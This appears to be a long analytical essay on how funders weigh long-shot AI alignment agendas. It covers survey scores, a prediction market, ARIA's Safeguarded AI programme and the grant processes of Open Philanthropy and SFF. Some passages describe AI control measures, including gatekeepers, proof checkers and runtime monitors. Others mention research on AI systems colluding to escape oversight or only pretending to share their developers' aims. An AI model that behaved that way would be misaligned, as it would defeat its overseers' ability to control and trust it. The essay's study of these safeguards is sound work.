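More ratings might not have helped much, because the survey's description of the area didn't cover the case for funding emulation as an alignment agenda, which is that trusted people, once copied, could help to control other AI systems. The description covered the theoretical problems of copying a brain accurately and ways to make sure that any emulation that gets built behaves safely and ethically, so it treated an emulation as one more system that might be dangerous. A respondent could have rated that work as unimportant and still thought it extremely valuable to use emulations to help control other AI systems.

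The survey's list did not include human enhancement. O'Brien and colleagues included only technical work on AI models and their immediate surroundings, such as the hardware the models run on and the tools that monitor them, which excludes raising the intelligence of the people who study AI. Of the other three long shots, the survey compares two and only names the third.

### Why equal scores can hide a tenfold difference

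A promise score resembles an expected value in that it multiplies how much success would matter by how easily money would bring it about. But O'Brien and colleagues asked only whether people agreed that the benefit, and the progress that money would buy, would be significant. To calculate an expected value, a funder would need to know the size of both.

Suppose respondents give Area A and Area B the same ratings, and that risk falls in proportion to the share of an area's problems that researchers solve. All of the numbers here are invented:

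| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 4 | 4 |
| Tractability | 3 | 3 |
| Promise score | 12 | 12 |
| Risk reduction if fully solved | 50 basis points | 250 basis points |
| Share of the problem that $10 million would solve | 2% | 4% |
| Expected risk reduction | 1 basis point | 10 basis points |

A respondent who believed these numbers could reasonably agree that solving either area would significantly reduce risk, and be neutral about whether a 2% or a 4% advance counts as significant. The two areas would then get the same ratings, even though $10 million would do ten times as much good in Area B.

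The five-point scale forces this compression. Promise scores can only range from 1 to 25, so no area can score more than 25 times as high as another. The best area scored only 4.6 times as high as the worst. Sempere's six researchers, who could enter any multiple, each valued their favourite document at more than 100,000 times their least favourite. They may have exaggerated, but if the true differences between research areas are anywhere near that large, promise scores cannot represent them.

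Even the order of the areas depends partly on the arbitrary choice to number answers from 1 to 5. Verifiable architectures tied at 13.06 with work on controlling access to AI models, which scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. If the same worded answers had been numbered from 0 to 4, verifiable architectures would have ranked higher, with 6.81 against 6.56 for access control.

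Multiplying averages is also a problem when experts are as divided as they were over verifiable architectures. A funder who gives all twelve opinions equal weight should multiply each person's ratings, then average the twelve results. If the respondents who rated importance highest also rated tractability highest, this would give 15.3 instead of 13.06. Some respondents would then have given the area the maximum score of 25 and others a score of 1 or 2, which is very different from most of them giving it a middling score.

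The definition of severe harm includes both an accident that kills 101 people and the extinction of humanity, so respondents could give 5 for importance to an area that would prevent only the accident. Proofs about power station software might well prevent accidents, but agent theory would do little to prevent them because its practitioners are mostly concerned with systems much more capable than today's. Funders who care mainly about extinction cannot tell from the ratings which kind of harm respondents had in mind.

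The importance question assumes that people use the solution, so the calculation leaves out the chance of adoption. Neither question covers whether the complete solution would arrive before the systems that need it. Respondents may have allowed for these factors anyway, but a funder can't tell how much.

Still, unlike most overviews of the field, the survey used the same definition of harm, budget and period for every area, and its tractability question was about additional money, so it at least addressed marginal value. Researchers could repeat it with little change and ask for percentages instead of agreement. Respondents would find those questions harder, and Sempere's experiments suggest that their answers would often be inconsistent, but the results would at least show a tenfold difference between two areas.

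### Importance and cost-effectiveness as separate lists

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) presents an agenda that the security company wrote with the research organisation RAND and others, drawing on more than 20 experts. The agenda lists the ten most important priorities and the ten most cost-effective ones separately, rather than multiplying importance by tractability.

The most cost-effective priorities tend to be shared foundations, such as common methods for assessing systems and responding to incidents. The most important ones tend to need governments and large institutions, or difficult technical research. Irregular gives the example of making confidential computing practical on a large scale. This technology uses special hardware to protect data and models during processing. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey similarly rated it 4.57 for importance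 but 3.43 for tractability.

With two lists, a funder can see that the most important work is often not the best use of the next dollar, which a single promise score can hide. But the agenda is about security, so it does not help anyone choose between a theory of agency and a programme of brain scanning. The cost-effectiveness top ten also gives only ranks, so the first item could be slightly better than the tenth or a hundred times better.

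### A market in reasons for success

None of these ratings includes a probability that a particular line of work will be what saves humanity. A market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, appears to provide one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set up the market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, which lists reasons why AGI might turn out well. The price of each is supposed to be the probability that it will be the reason if the outcome is good. The outcome counts as good only if existing people avoid death and other awful fates and the future achieves at least 20% of its potential value.

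Two of the options are relevant to the long shots. In the first, someone discovers a new kind of AI that is much easier to align than deep learning and matures fast enough to overtake it. Formal methods or agent theory might contribute to such a discovery, but so might unrelated work. In the second, countries cooperate to delay powerful AGI until people have developed human enhancement, uploading (brain emulation) or some other way out of danger.

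When the Manifold market had 593 traders, it had the new kind of AI at 6% and worldwide coordination at 3%. Three earlier copies of the page, all from after July 2025, show different prices. They date from when the market had 559, 582 and 585 traders, and the copy with 559 has the new kind of AI at 9% and coordination at 7%. The last column of the table covers a third option, in which an AGI that nobody could align happens to have goals that favor a universe that is good for humans.

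| Number of traders | New, more alignable AI | Coordination, then enhancement or uploading | Good by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 559 | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| 582 | 7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 585 | 5% | 1.3% | 33% |
| 593 | 6% | 3% | 1.3% |

The price of the "lucky outcome" option rose from 1.5% to 33% while only three more people joined the market, then fell back. It is hard to think of news about AI that would justify both changes. Before the jump, a trader had already remarked that the probabilities were very easy to move. The option for a new kind of AI once reached 80%, which traders attributed in comments to one person with strong beliefs about it. That person wrote that the bets were mainly meant to convey information to people who influence research, so the 80% price may have been more an attempt to promote the idea than a forecast.

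Prices differ in other versions of the market. In a duplicate with 13 traders, which unlike the original allowed people to bet against an option, the new kind of AI was at 20%, coordination was at 6%, and a crash programme of human enhancement that succeeds without any slowdown in AI was at 1.1%. In a version where traders wrote their own answers, one of the leading reasons for a good outcome was that Yudkowsky listened to a trader called Krantz, at 14%.

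### Being the reason and being worth funding

Even perfectly accurate prices would not show where extra funding would do the most good. The leading option, at 19% when the market had 593 traders, was that something simple works, such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being nice. If AGI has a 50% chance of turning out well, that option accounts for 9.5 of those 50 percentage points. But if alignment is that easy, companies may manage it without extra funding, and another $10 million might add nothing.

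The coordination option, at 3%, would account for only 1.5 percentage points. Suppose that $10 million for enhancement research raised this to 1.52 points, and that all the additional successes came in situations that would otherwise have ended badly. The money would then reduce the risk by 2 basis points, despite going to an option with less than a sixth of the probability. An option with a small share of the credit for success can therefore have a high marginal value, and vice versa.

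The assumption about what would otherwise have happened matters. If enhanced researchers solve alignment, they may get the credit even though ordinary researchers would have solved it a year later. Extra money for enhancement would then change who produced the good outcome without making it more likely.

The options are also much broader than research agendas. One option combines coordination and enhancement under a single price. A trader might put it at 1% because they think enhancement would certainly work given enough time but countries will never agree to wait. Another might choose the same number because they expect countries to agree but enhancement to fail. The first might see great value in diplomacy and the second in biology, but readers can't infer either view from the price.

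### Bets that may never pay

A prediction market works best when traders soon learn who was right and the winners collect. Here they must wait until AGI has arrived and its long-term results are clear enough to judge, and one trader pointed out that nobody can collect after dying. Because the prices are meant to apply only to good outcomes, that would matter little if traders could count on a fair settlement after one, but they can't. The duplicate market's page lists a related market that gave a 29% chance that Yudkowsky's would resolve as "N/A", which on Manifold means cancelling it and returning the stakes.

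Delay and cancellation both weaken the incentive to correct a wrong price, especially a low one. A trader who is certain that an option priced at 3% is the wrong answer has to tie up 97 units of play money for the chance to win 3. With a 29% chance of cancellation, the expected gain is only about 2, and it may take many years to arrive. Most people can find a better use for 97 units, so an option worth almost nothing can stay at 3%. This problem is most serious at low prices like those of the coordination option, which has been between 1% and 7% in the copies of the original market.

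A trader who does not expect to collect can still profit by selling to someone else at a higher price. This rewards predicting what other people will pay instead of what will happen. One trader called the market a "keynesian beauty contest", after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investors to newspaper readers who win a prize for guessing which faces other readers will find prettiest.

The market would be difficult to settle even after a clear success, because several options could be partly right. For example, enhanced humans might use earlier AI systems to help design a new kind of AI during a global pause. One option includes a note that it could be true at the same time as others. Traders therefore have to predict how Yudkowsky would divide the credit as well as what will happen. The long list of options may also affect prices by making a good outcome seem likelier than it is. Yudkowsky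 warns on the page that people tend to give a possibility more probability once it is split into many parts.

The market shows that some people interested in AI risk think the most likely route to safety is neither a new kind of AI nor a pause for enhancement. To judge whether one of these two is twice or ten times as likely as the other, a funder would need a much more stable market, with narrower options and a reliable way to settle them.

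### A chain of guesses about formal methods

Anyone can make up a set of probabilities for an agenda and multiply them. *Provable / Guaranteed Safe AI*, a page from an earlier edition of the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, does this for formal methods. It estimates the chance that provably safe AI will be the dominant approach when transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly, arrives:

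| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Technically feasible by 2035 | 15–30% |
| As capable as other AI, if feasible | 20–40% |
| Adopted, if equally capable | 40–60% |
| All three | 1.2–7.2% |

The page gives a central estimate of 3–5%, after an unexplained adjustment for correlations and unknown factors, but elsewhere its main figure is 1–5%. It names no author for the numbers and supports each with about a line of reasoning. A language model appears to have written at least the summary, which is labelled "LLM Summary". The site is marked as deprecated and links to a newer version. The table is a useful example of what such estimates look like, but not evidence of how likely formal methods are to succeed.

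The reasoning behind the first step shows why. According to the page, existing tools can verify AI models with about a million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while the most advanced models have over a trillion. The tools improve about tenfold every three years, so closing this millionfold gap would take 18 years. The page itself puts the date at 2039–2042. Yet it bases its 15–30% chance of success by 2035 on the same rate of progress and on needing only three or four more doublings, when a millionfold increase takes about 20.

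The size of the gap may be the wrong thing to measure. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme, a program that humans can inspect would check proofs that the model submits, so nobody would have to verify every parameter of the model. The main difficulty would then be describing the world accurately enough for the proofs to apply to it, which the page also lists as a critical unsolved problem. A better estimate of the first step would start from that difficulty, and could be higher or lower than 15–30%.

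Multiplying the steps makes their dependence on one another clear, and it resembles what a funder would need to do to calculate an expected value. But the estimate leaves out the disasters that proofs about a few critical systems might prevent while most AI remained unverified. It also leaves out how much safer the world would be if formal methods did become dominant. If someone assumed that dominance would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, a 3% chance of it would lower the risk by 15 basis points in expectation. That would be the value of the whole agenda, and a funder would still need to know how much another $10 million would raise any of the three probabilities.

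## How ARIA justifies its bet on formal methods

ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, is funding formal methods without having published such an estimate. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it has committed £59 million to the programme of that name, which started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA has published two versions of the programme's thesis, which sets out what it is betting on and why. Both are titled *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director and the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wrote the first in 2024, and his successor, Nora Ammann, wrote the second in May 2026.

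### Three conditions instead of a ranking

Both theses begin with the conditions every ARIA programme must meet. Each programme should aim for a capability that would change what people consider possible or valuable, could bring massive social and economic returns, and is unlikely to exist unless ARIA steps in.

Whether a programme meets these conditions doesn't depend on what else ARIA could have funded. The second condition is about the size of the benefit and the third is about what ARIA's money would add, and both would enter an expected value calculation. None of the conditions concerns the chance of success, so a programme with a 1% chance could qualify as easily as one with a 50% chance.

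The argument for choosing programmes this way is that ranking them is so hard. To compare formal methods with brain emulation, ARIA would have to estimate every factor in the formula for both, and people who attempt such estimates often disagree tenfold or more. A director can judge formal methods by their own thesis just by checking whether the claims the programme depends on still hold, and can stop funding any part whose claim has failed. ARIA couldn't use a ranking to decide when to do that. The drawback is that ARIA can't learn this way whether £59 million would do more good elsewhere, because a programme could reach all its goals and still be a worse use of the money than one nobody considered.

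Dalrymple's thesis suits this approach because he designed each of its three technical areas to refute a particular objection:

| Technical area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can model systems such as power grids and write specifications for them |
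| 2. Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | A trained controller, tested in simulation, that has proven safety bounds and outperforms controllers without them |
| 3. Applications | Nobody would use such AI, because ordinary AI would be available | An organisation that keeps a system of this kind in everyday use |

The first two objections are reasons to doubt P(technical success), and the third is a reason to doubt P(adopted). Dalrymple thought that refuting any one would make the programme valuable, and that refuting all three would reveal a path to safe transformative AI.

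He did compare his approach qualitatively with two rivals. He argued that a proof could cover every situation, which neither a fixed list of test questions nor skilled testers trying to provoke dangerous behaviour can do. He also said that very few people were working on such guarantees, because most considered them impossible or impractical. That supports ARIA's third condition, since public money may add a lot in a field that others have written off, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to do so.

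### From world model to gatekeeper

Dalrymple's design has advanced AI do most of the hard work without requiring anyone to trust the AI. One of his examples is balancing an electricity grid.

Engineers and AI assistants would first build a mathematical model of the grid and its surroundings. People would have to audit this world model, because every later guarantee depends on it. The model would include probabilities, such as the chance that a generator fails, and uncertainties that nobody can responsibly assign a probability to. For these uncertainties, a proof has to hold in the worst case the model allows.

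The engineers would then write a safety specification in the language of the model. It might cap the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The comparison with doing nothing matters because people get hurt around power grids anyway, so no controller could meet a specification that forbade all injuries.

Next, developers would train a controller, and an AI system would search for a proof that the controller meets the specification. The result would be a proof certificate, a record detailed enough for a simple program to check each step. Finding the proof may take a very capable AI, but checking it doesn't. So a dishonest or mistaken AI could fail to produce a valid certificate, but it could not get a false one past a sound checker.

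The gatekeeper, an AI safeguard that uses these parts, would let the controller act only within the limits that the proof covers. While the controller runs, a monitor would compare incoming data with the world model to check that the model still matches reality. If the system could no longer verify the main controller's actions, it would switch to a backup controller that performs less well but is safe in a wider range of situations.

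### Fifteen years and 5%

The first thesis set an economic target for the end of the programme. In at least one narrow field, AI with safety guarantees should perform better and more robustly than existing operations, and its full deployment there should have a net present value of billions of pounds. When choosing fields, Dalrymple looked for problems where mastery on a large scale would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

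He also gave conditions for the programme to reduce the risk from AI worldwide. Scientists would have to agree that AI with guarantees could defend humanity against rogue AI in less than 15 years, and that in the meantime it would bring more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. Governments and companies would then have a reason to agree to use only AI of this kind.

An appendix to the thesis explains why, using a game with two players who each choose safe AI or mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned is worth 1. For *T* years, safe AI earns only a fraction *a* of what mainstream AI would earn. After that the dangerous period is over and nobody has to hold back. If money a year from now is worth γ times as much as money today, safe AI keeps this share of the total value:

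share kept = *a* × (1 − γ^*T*) + γ^*T*

Dalrymple discounts the future at 5.33% a year, so γ is 1/1.0533. He expects that after a successful programme safe AI would take 10 years and earn 16.9% of mainstream returns in the meantime, which gives a share of about 66%. The formula gives these results for the other situations he describes:

| | Years needed | Returns meanwhile | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
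| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| What would be true after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 66% |

A player who breaks the agreement while the other keeps it will almost certainly win the race, but with mainstream AI, which Dalrymple gives a 50% chance of causing an accident. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth about 0.5. If safe AI never causes accidents, keeping the agreement is worth the share in the last column, so keeping it is better than breaking it in the second and third situations but not in the first. The two conditions seem to come from this comparison. At 14 years and 5%, keeping the agreement is worth 0.51, slightly more than breaking it. At 15 years, keeping it is worth 0.49, slightly less than breaking it.

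Dalrymple chose the 50% figure using a mathematical argument about which probability expresses the least confidence either way, so it is not a forecast. It describes the danger of mainstream AI, not the programme's chance of success. But the argument for cooperation depends on this figure, because even in the most favourable of the three situations, players do better by breaking the agreement once they believe the chance of an accident is below about 34%.

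A player might also refuse because of the economic cost. A response to the plan, *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* (Davidad is Dalrymple's online name), supports ambitious projects of this kind but doubts that anyone would accept what amounts to a 95% tax on AI's economic value.

### Moving the money

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine-learning work in Technical Area 2. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the award. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had become more likely than not to select none of the applicants. He now expected ordinary commercial progress to supply many of the capabilities that the team would have developed, so a dedicated team was worth much less.

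The £18 million went to the mathematical and software tools of Technical Area 1. That is more than the £14.2 million total that Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) listed for an earlier call to build the tools' software and user interfaces. ARIA also widened the tools' purpose beyond controlling physical systems to other problems, including verifying software and hardware.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications such as energy grids and supply chains, though it let existing projects finish, and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. Ammann, who had helped run the programme as its technical specialist, became director, and Dalrymple became technical advisor. The name "Technical Area 2" now refers to applications, because the old Technical Area 2 no longer exists. ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, with aims ranging from containing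 AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is also accepting further proposals, with awards of £2.5–3.5 million per team according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page says that teams will work in eight-week cycles and that a separate group will attack each system they verify.

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), a letter inviting applications, compares formal methods with finding and fixing bugs one at a time. AI helps attackers and defenders about equally in finding bugs, but defenders also have to distribute each fix, which gives attackers time. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. The obstacle has been the amount of work required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years. AI may remove much of that work. Ammann cites a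 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which ordinary AI models produced verified code for 27% to 82% of tasks, depending on the proof language.

These results are good evidence that AI can reduce the work needed to produce proofs. But as Ammann acknowledges, a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and getting those right for a real system is still hard. Ammann also compares two ways to secure software, so her comparison can help ARIA choose a method of cyber defence, but not choose between formal methods and another alignment agenda.

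### The reasons as changes to the formula

ARIA's reasons can be restated fairly easily as changes to an expected value, though ARIA did not express them that way. Faster AI progress raised one factor and lowered another, and it also changed how much the £18 million would have added.

As an invented example, suppose that in 2024 the necessary machine-learning methods had a 10% chance of existing by 2028 without ARIA's team and a 30% chance with it, and that by late 2025 those chances had risen to 60% and 65%. Technical success would be more likely, but ARIA's money would add 5 percentage points instead of 20. A funder who looked only at the chance of success would find the project more attractive, even though it had become a worse use of money. ARIA's third condition leads to the right decision here, because the capability had become likely without ARIA's help.

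The same progress lowered P(in time). In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple recalls estimating in 2022 that the plan would take 5 to 10 years and so finish between 2027 and 2032. He now considers that too late to keep extremely dangerous AI from being deployed.

P(adopted) also fell. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and Dalrymple thinks an agreement to slow down is no longer viable. He partly blames a reported project to end China's dependence on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML, because a government that expects to catch up has less reason to accept limits. He also thinks perceived risk has fallen since about 2024. He says coordination would be easy if everyone believed the chance of catastrophe was 50% or more.

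His own game predicts this. With a 50% chance of an accident, a player gets 0.66 for keeping the agreement and 0.5 for breaking it. If both players think the chance is 5%, breaking it is worth 0.95. A successful programme could make safe AI faster and more profitable, but not by enough to close that gap.

ARIA gives another reason for the move to cybersecurity. The original plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but they have since done so. A safer way of using a dangerous model does much less to prevent misuse when anyone can use the model directly.

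The new applications don't need a treaty. Dalrymple's leading example in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall, which a water company could install regardless of what other countries do. A firewall should therefore have a much higher P(adopted) than a worldwide system of gatekeepers, but it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by less. If gatekeepers had a 1% chance of adoption and verified firewalls had a 50% chance, the firewalls would be equally valuable if, once adopted, they reduced the risk by a fiftieth as much, other things being equal. Whether they would do so depends on how large a part cyberattacks would play in an AI catastrophe, which ARIA has not published an estimate of.

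The changes also affect the harm the programme might do. Dalrymple warned in the first thesis that success in machine learning would make AI substantially easier to misuse, and he planned to keep that work secret. The tools, by contrast, are open source, and he hopes AI companies will train their models on them. ARIA says this would benefit both sides, because better models would make the tools more useful. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would consider part of this harmful.

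### Success under the new thesis

Ammann defines success within the programme's lifetime as credible demonstrations on important systems and the tools that make those demonstrations possible. She expects it to have an impact in three ways. Its teams will produce verified systems that users can compare with their current ones. Other people may build on the open tools after the funding ends, and she thinks the most important applications will come from them. The demonstrations may also change what engineers, regulators and AI safety researchers believe is achievable.

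By the end of 2027, an outsider could easily check whether a verified system survived the attacks on it and whether anyone installed it. The effects on later projects and on people's beliefs will take longer to measure, and it will be hard to say how much of them ARIA caused.

The new thesis also lists questions that Ammann has not settled: how much formal methods can gain from AI agents that people cannot fully trust, whether it is safe to assume that the most advanced models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030, how quickly the methods will spread beyond cybersecurity, and who will maintain the tools after the programme ends. Calculating an expected value would require a probability for each, but Ammann gives none. She also doesn't compare the programme with agent theory, brain emulation or human enhancement.

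The thesis no longer includes the conditions of 15 years and 5%, or the plan for an international agreement that they supported. This shows a weakness in judging a programme by its own thesis, because the director can rewrite the thesis. In 2024, the programme aimed to show that an organisation would rely on a gatekeeper for a critical physical system. It may now end without fully testing that claim and still succeed by the 2026 standards.

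ARIA was right to respond to the evidence rather than continue with a machine-learning award that its own director no longer believed in, and it published its reasons. But those reasons explain only why the £18 million would do more good in tooling than in machine learning. They don't compare tooling with anything outside the programme, where a ranking of agendas would have been useful.

Such a ranking would also have to deal with overlap between agendas. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists Learning-Theoretic AI Safety, an agent-theory project led by Vanessa Kosoy that has since closed. Dalrymple's early plan used a theory of uncertainty that Kosoy helped to develop. If that theory had made the proofs possible, the credit could have belonged to both agendas.

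### Published odds for Dalrymple's plan

Dalrymple and several outside assessors have published verbal judgements of the plan and estimates of how long the work would take, but neither Dalrymple nor ARIA appears to have published a numerical probability that it will succeed. The 1–5% estimate on the Longterm Wiki page is for provably safe AI in general becoming dominant, and it has little support.

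Dalrymple first described the plan in 2022 under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It rested on four hypotheses:

- People can build a world model that they understand and that is accurate enough for the task.
- Some set of formal conditions would make human survival very likely if an AI system met them.
- AI can help to prove that a trained system meets those conditions, soon enough for a sufficiently powerful coalition to adopt the method.
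- Developers can train AI systems to pursue goals only for a limited time.

He thought the plan would work if all four hypotheses were true. He called them all "quite plausible", especially compared with the assumptions behind other long-term hopes for AI safety, and was pretty confident of the fourth. The phrase is too vague to give useful odds. If the hypotheses are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 6% if "quite plausible" means 50%, and 41% if it means 80%.

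He also expected that if a hypothesis failed, people would notice before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. That would limit the harm from the finished system, but it wouldn't prevent the misuse of partial results that he warned about in 2024.

The most detailed outside assessment is *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, April 2023), which called the plan crazy but worth exploring, given how hard the problem is. One of their main worries was that the plan needs AI close to human level to build the world model, while the leading companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. They thought OpenAI's rival plan, to have AI systems do alignment research, might be more realistic. They also quote Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubted that Dalrymple's technical hopes would work out but thought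 the plan might be feasible if they did.

About two years later, one of the two authors reviewed the plan and concluded that it was "probably not going to happen in time", which puts the chance below 50% with no lower limit. The reviewer praised Dalrymple's success in winning funding and allies. The reviewer's main concern was that nobody had built even a toy version, such as a simple video game modelled with the theory of uncertainty that the plan relied on. The reviewer argued that someone should have built one by then if it was easy, and that it would be important to know if it was hard.

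Estimates of the time needed differ widely. Dalrymple recalls that in 2022 he predicted 5 to 10 years and Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, predicted 30 to 60. Much of this disagreement is about the world model. Dalrymple told Kolly and Segerie that the model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Another reviewer of their post found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be that easy, and doubted that anyone could use the method to prove even a robot factory safe.

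In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple replies that a world model does not have to simulate the world. Nobody can predict the weather 15 years ahead, but a model might still support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. He also argues that people could check the assumptions behind a proof that was too complicated to understand, because good scientific theories are fairly simple, even when the machines people build with them are not.

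This is a good answer to the objection that the model would need to reproduce everything in detail. It is less reassuring about time, because Dalrymple expects the audit to require many thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI. The method also has a limited range, because he would give a superintelligent AI only problems with a single correct solution, to stop it from hiding anything in its answers. For the design of a face mask, that might mean adding some 50 tie-breaking criteria. He estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly generate 5–12% of GDP. Even if the technique worked, companies would have a strong incentive to use less restricted AI for everything else.

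Dalrymple's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe has fallen from more than 70% in 2022 to less than 5%, mainly because he thinks recent AI models are developing something like wisdom, not because of progress on proofs. By his current estimate, even a perfect version of the formal methods plan could reduce the risk by less than 5 percentage points, whereas in 2022 it could in principle have reduced it by many tens of points.

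## How funders choose among unlike agendas without publishing expected values

ARIA gives each programme its own director and budget, so formal methods and agent theory never compete for the same grant. Charitable funders face the choice more directly, because people working on very different agendas apply to them for the same money. Two of the best-known, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), both try to do the most good per dollar, but neither appears to have published an expected value for any of the four long shots.

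### Expecting most grants to fail

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, calls its approach hits-based giving. It will support work that is "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value is high enough, and it suspects that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. Holden Karnofsky, who set out the approach in 2016, would be equally happy to spend $1 million on preventing 500 deaths for certain or on a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

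Karnofsky's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. These cases show that one successful risky grant can justify many failures, but not how often such grants succeed, because nobody has counted the forgotten grants that looked just as promising at the time.

Ideally, Karnofsky would give every possible outcome a probability, but he thinks funders often can't estimate expected value even roughly. He suggests asking instead how much good a project would do if it achieved its long-term goals, and how much harm it could do if it were misguided. The first question hardly separates the four long shots, since supporters of each can describe a future in which it prevents a catastrophe. The second separates them better, because critics of brain emulation and human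 enhancement have described specific ways those two could increase the risk.

Much therefore depends on who is judging. Karnofsky wants only a few people to make decisions, because a compromise among many tends to produce grants that are easy to defend but rarely outstanding. In his ideal case, a trusted staff member who knows a field deeply is excited about someone whose approach few others appreciate. That is a sensible way to choose within a field, but someone still has to divide the money when one specialist is excited about a theorem and another about a brain scanner.

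Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, describes a partial answer called worldview diversification, which means supporting the most promising work according to each of several perspectives. A funder can do this without deciding which perspective is right, but it must still decide how to divide the money among them.

### Eight stars and three daggers

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical work in 21 areas. It starred the eight areas Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund and put a dagger beside three in which proposals would have to meet a high standard. The starred areas included tests of whether AI systems could work together to escape human oversight, and experiments on AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

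The areas marked with daggers were more transparent AI designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Agent theorists would probably have had to apply under one of the last two. Formal verification had no area of its own. The nearest was a starred area on using a model's internal structure to estimate the chance of behaviour too rare for testers to find. The list did not include brain emulation or human enhancement.

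Open Philanthropy said that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to show which were objectively the most important, so it should not be read as a ranking of agendas by value. It also didn't say why the moonshots faced a high bar. It may have thought they had little chance of success, expected most of the proposals to be weak, or had too few people who could tell good projects from bad ones. The reason matters to donors. If Open Philanthropy lacked qualified evaluators, someone who understood agent theory could find excellent projects it had missed. That expertise would be worth much less if the ideas themselves were poor.

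According to *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, Open Philanthropy's evaluators consider a policy proposal's cost-effectiveness along with its theory of change, risks and scale, and the applicant's track record and strategic judgement. When applicants are strong on different criteria, the evaluators have to weigh the criteria by judgement.

### Drawing a curve for every applicant

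SFF, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, comes much closer to calculating marginal value. In its S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), several recommenders each work out what they would do with the money and compete to persuade the funder. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this method with giving money to a foundation and leaving the details to its staff.

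Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) outlines the procedure, and the details of the curves and turns below come from a recommender's account of the 2021 round:

1. Tallinn and the organisers choose the recommenders. There were 12 in 2025, divided into a Main Track and two smaller tracks concerned with freedom and fairness.
2. For each applicant they evaluate, recommenders draw a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. In 2021 they set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between.
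3. The recommenders discuss the applicants they disagree about and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. The software simulates the recommenders taking turns. On each turn, a recommender gives $1,000 to the applicant where their curve says it would do the most good, until the money runs out.
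6. Tallinn can adjust the results before settling the grants.

Suppose a recommender has $400,000 and two applicants. The first dollar to Applicant X does 10 units of good, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $500,000. The first dollar to Applicant Y does 4 units, and the value falls in a straight line to zero at $1 million. X receives all of the first $300,000, because until then another dollar to X does more good than the first dollar to Y. The two share the remaining $100,000, so X ends up with about $317,000 and Y with about $83,000. At that point another dollar would do about 3.7 units of good for either applicant.

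The end of the curve matters as much as the beginning. If the recommender had decided that X could use only $250,000, X would have received about $173,000, even though its first dollar would still have been worth two and a half times as much as Y's. This gives applicants a reason to ask for more than they need, because a recommender who believes them will draw a longer curve.

These curves express relative values. A recommender who multiplied all their curves by ten would fund the same applicants, because the software uses the curves only to choose among that person's options. Tallinn's curves determine how much weight each recommender gets. Funders can therefore use the S-process to compare agent theory with human enhancement without anyone estimating how many basis points of risk either would remove.

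Areas that divided the experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey could get middling scores, whereas SFF designed the S-process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about. Since 2024 the process has also included a simulated recommender that uses the average of all the recommenders' curves. In 2025, SFF allocated $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total using this average.

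### Mistakes in the curves

A recommender can easily draw a curve that doesn't match what they think. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of the 2026 recommenders, describes a smart and experienced colleague whose curves initially assigned no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. After the poster objected, the colleague raised the limit for some applicants. Another recommender, who thought the example might be about them, endorsed the post but said the limit had made more sense in context.

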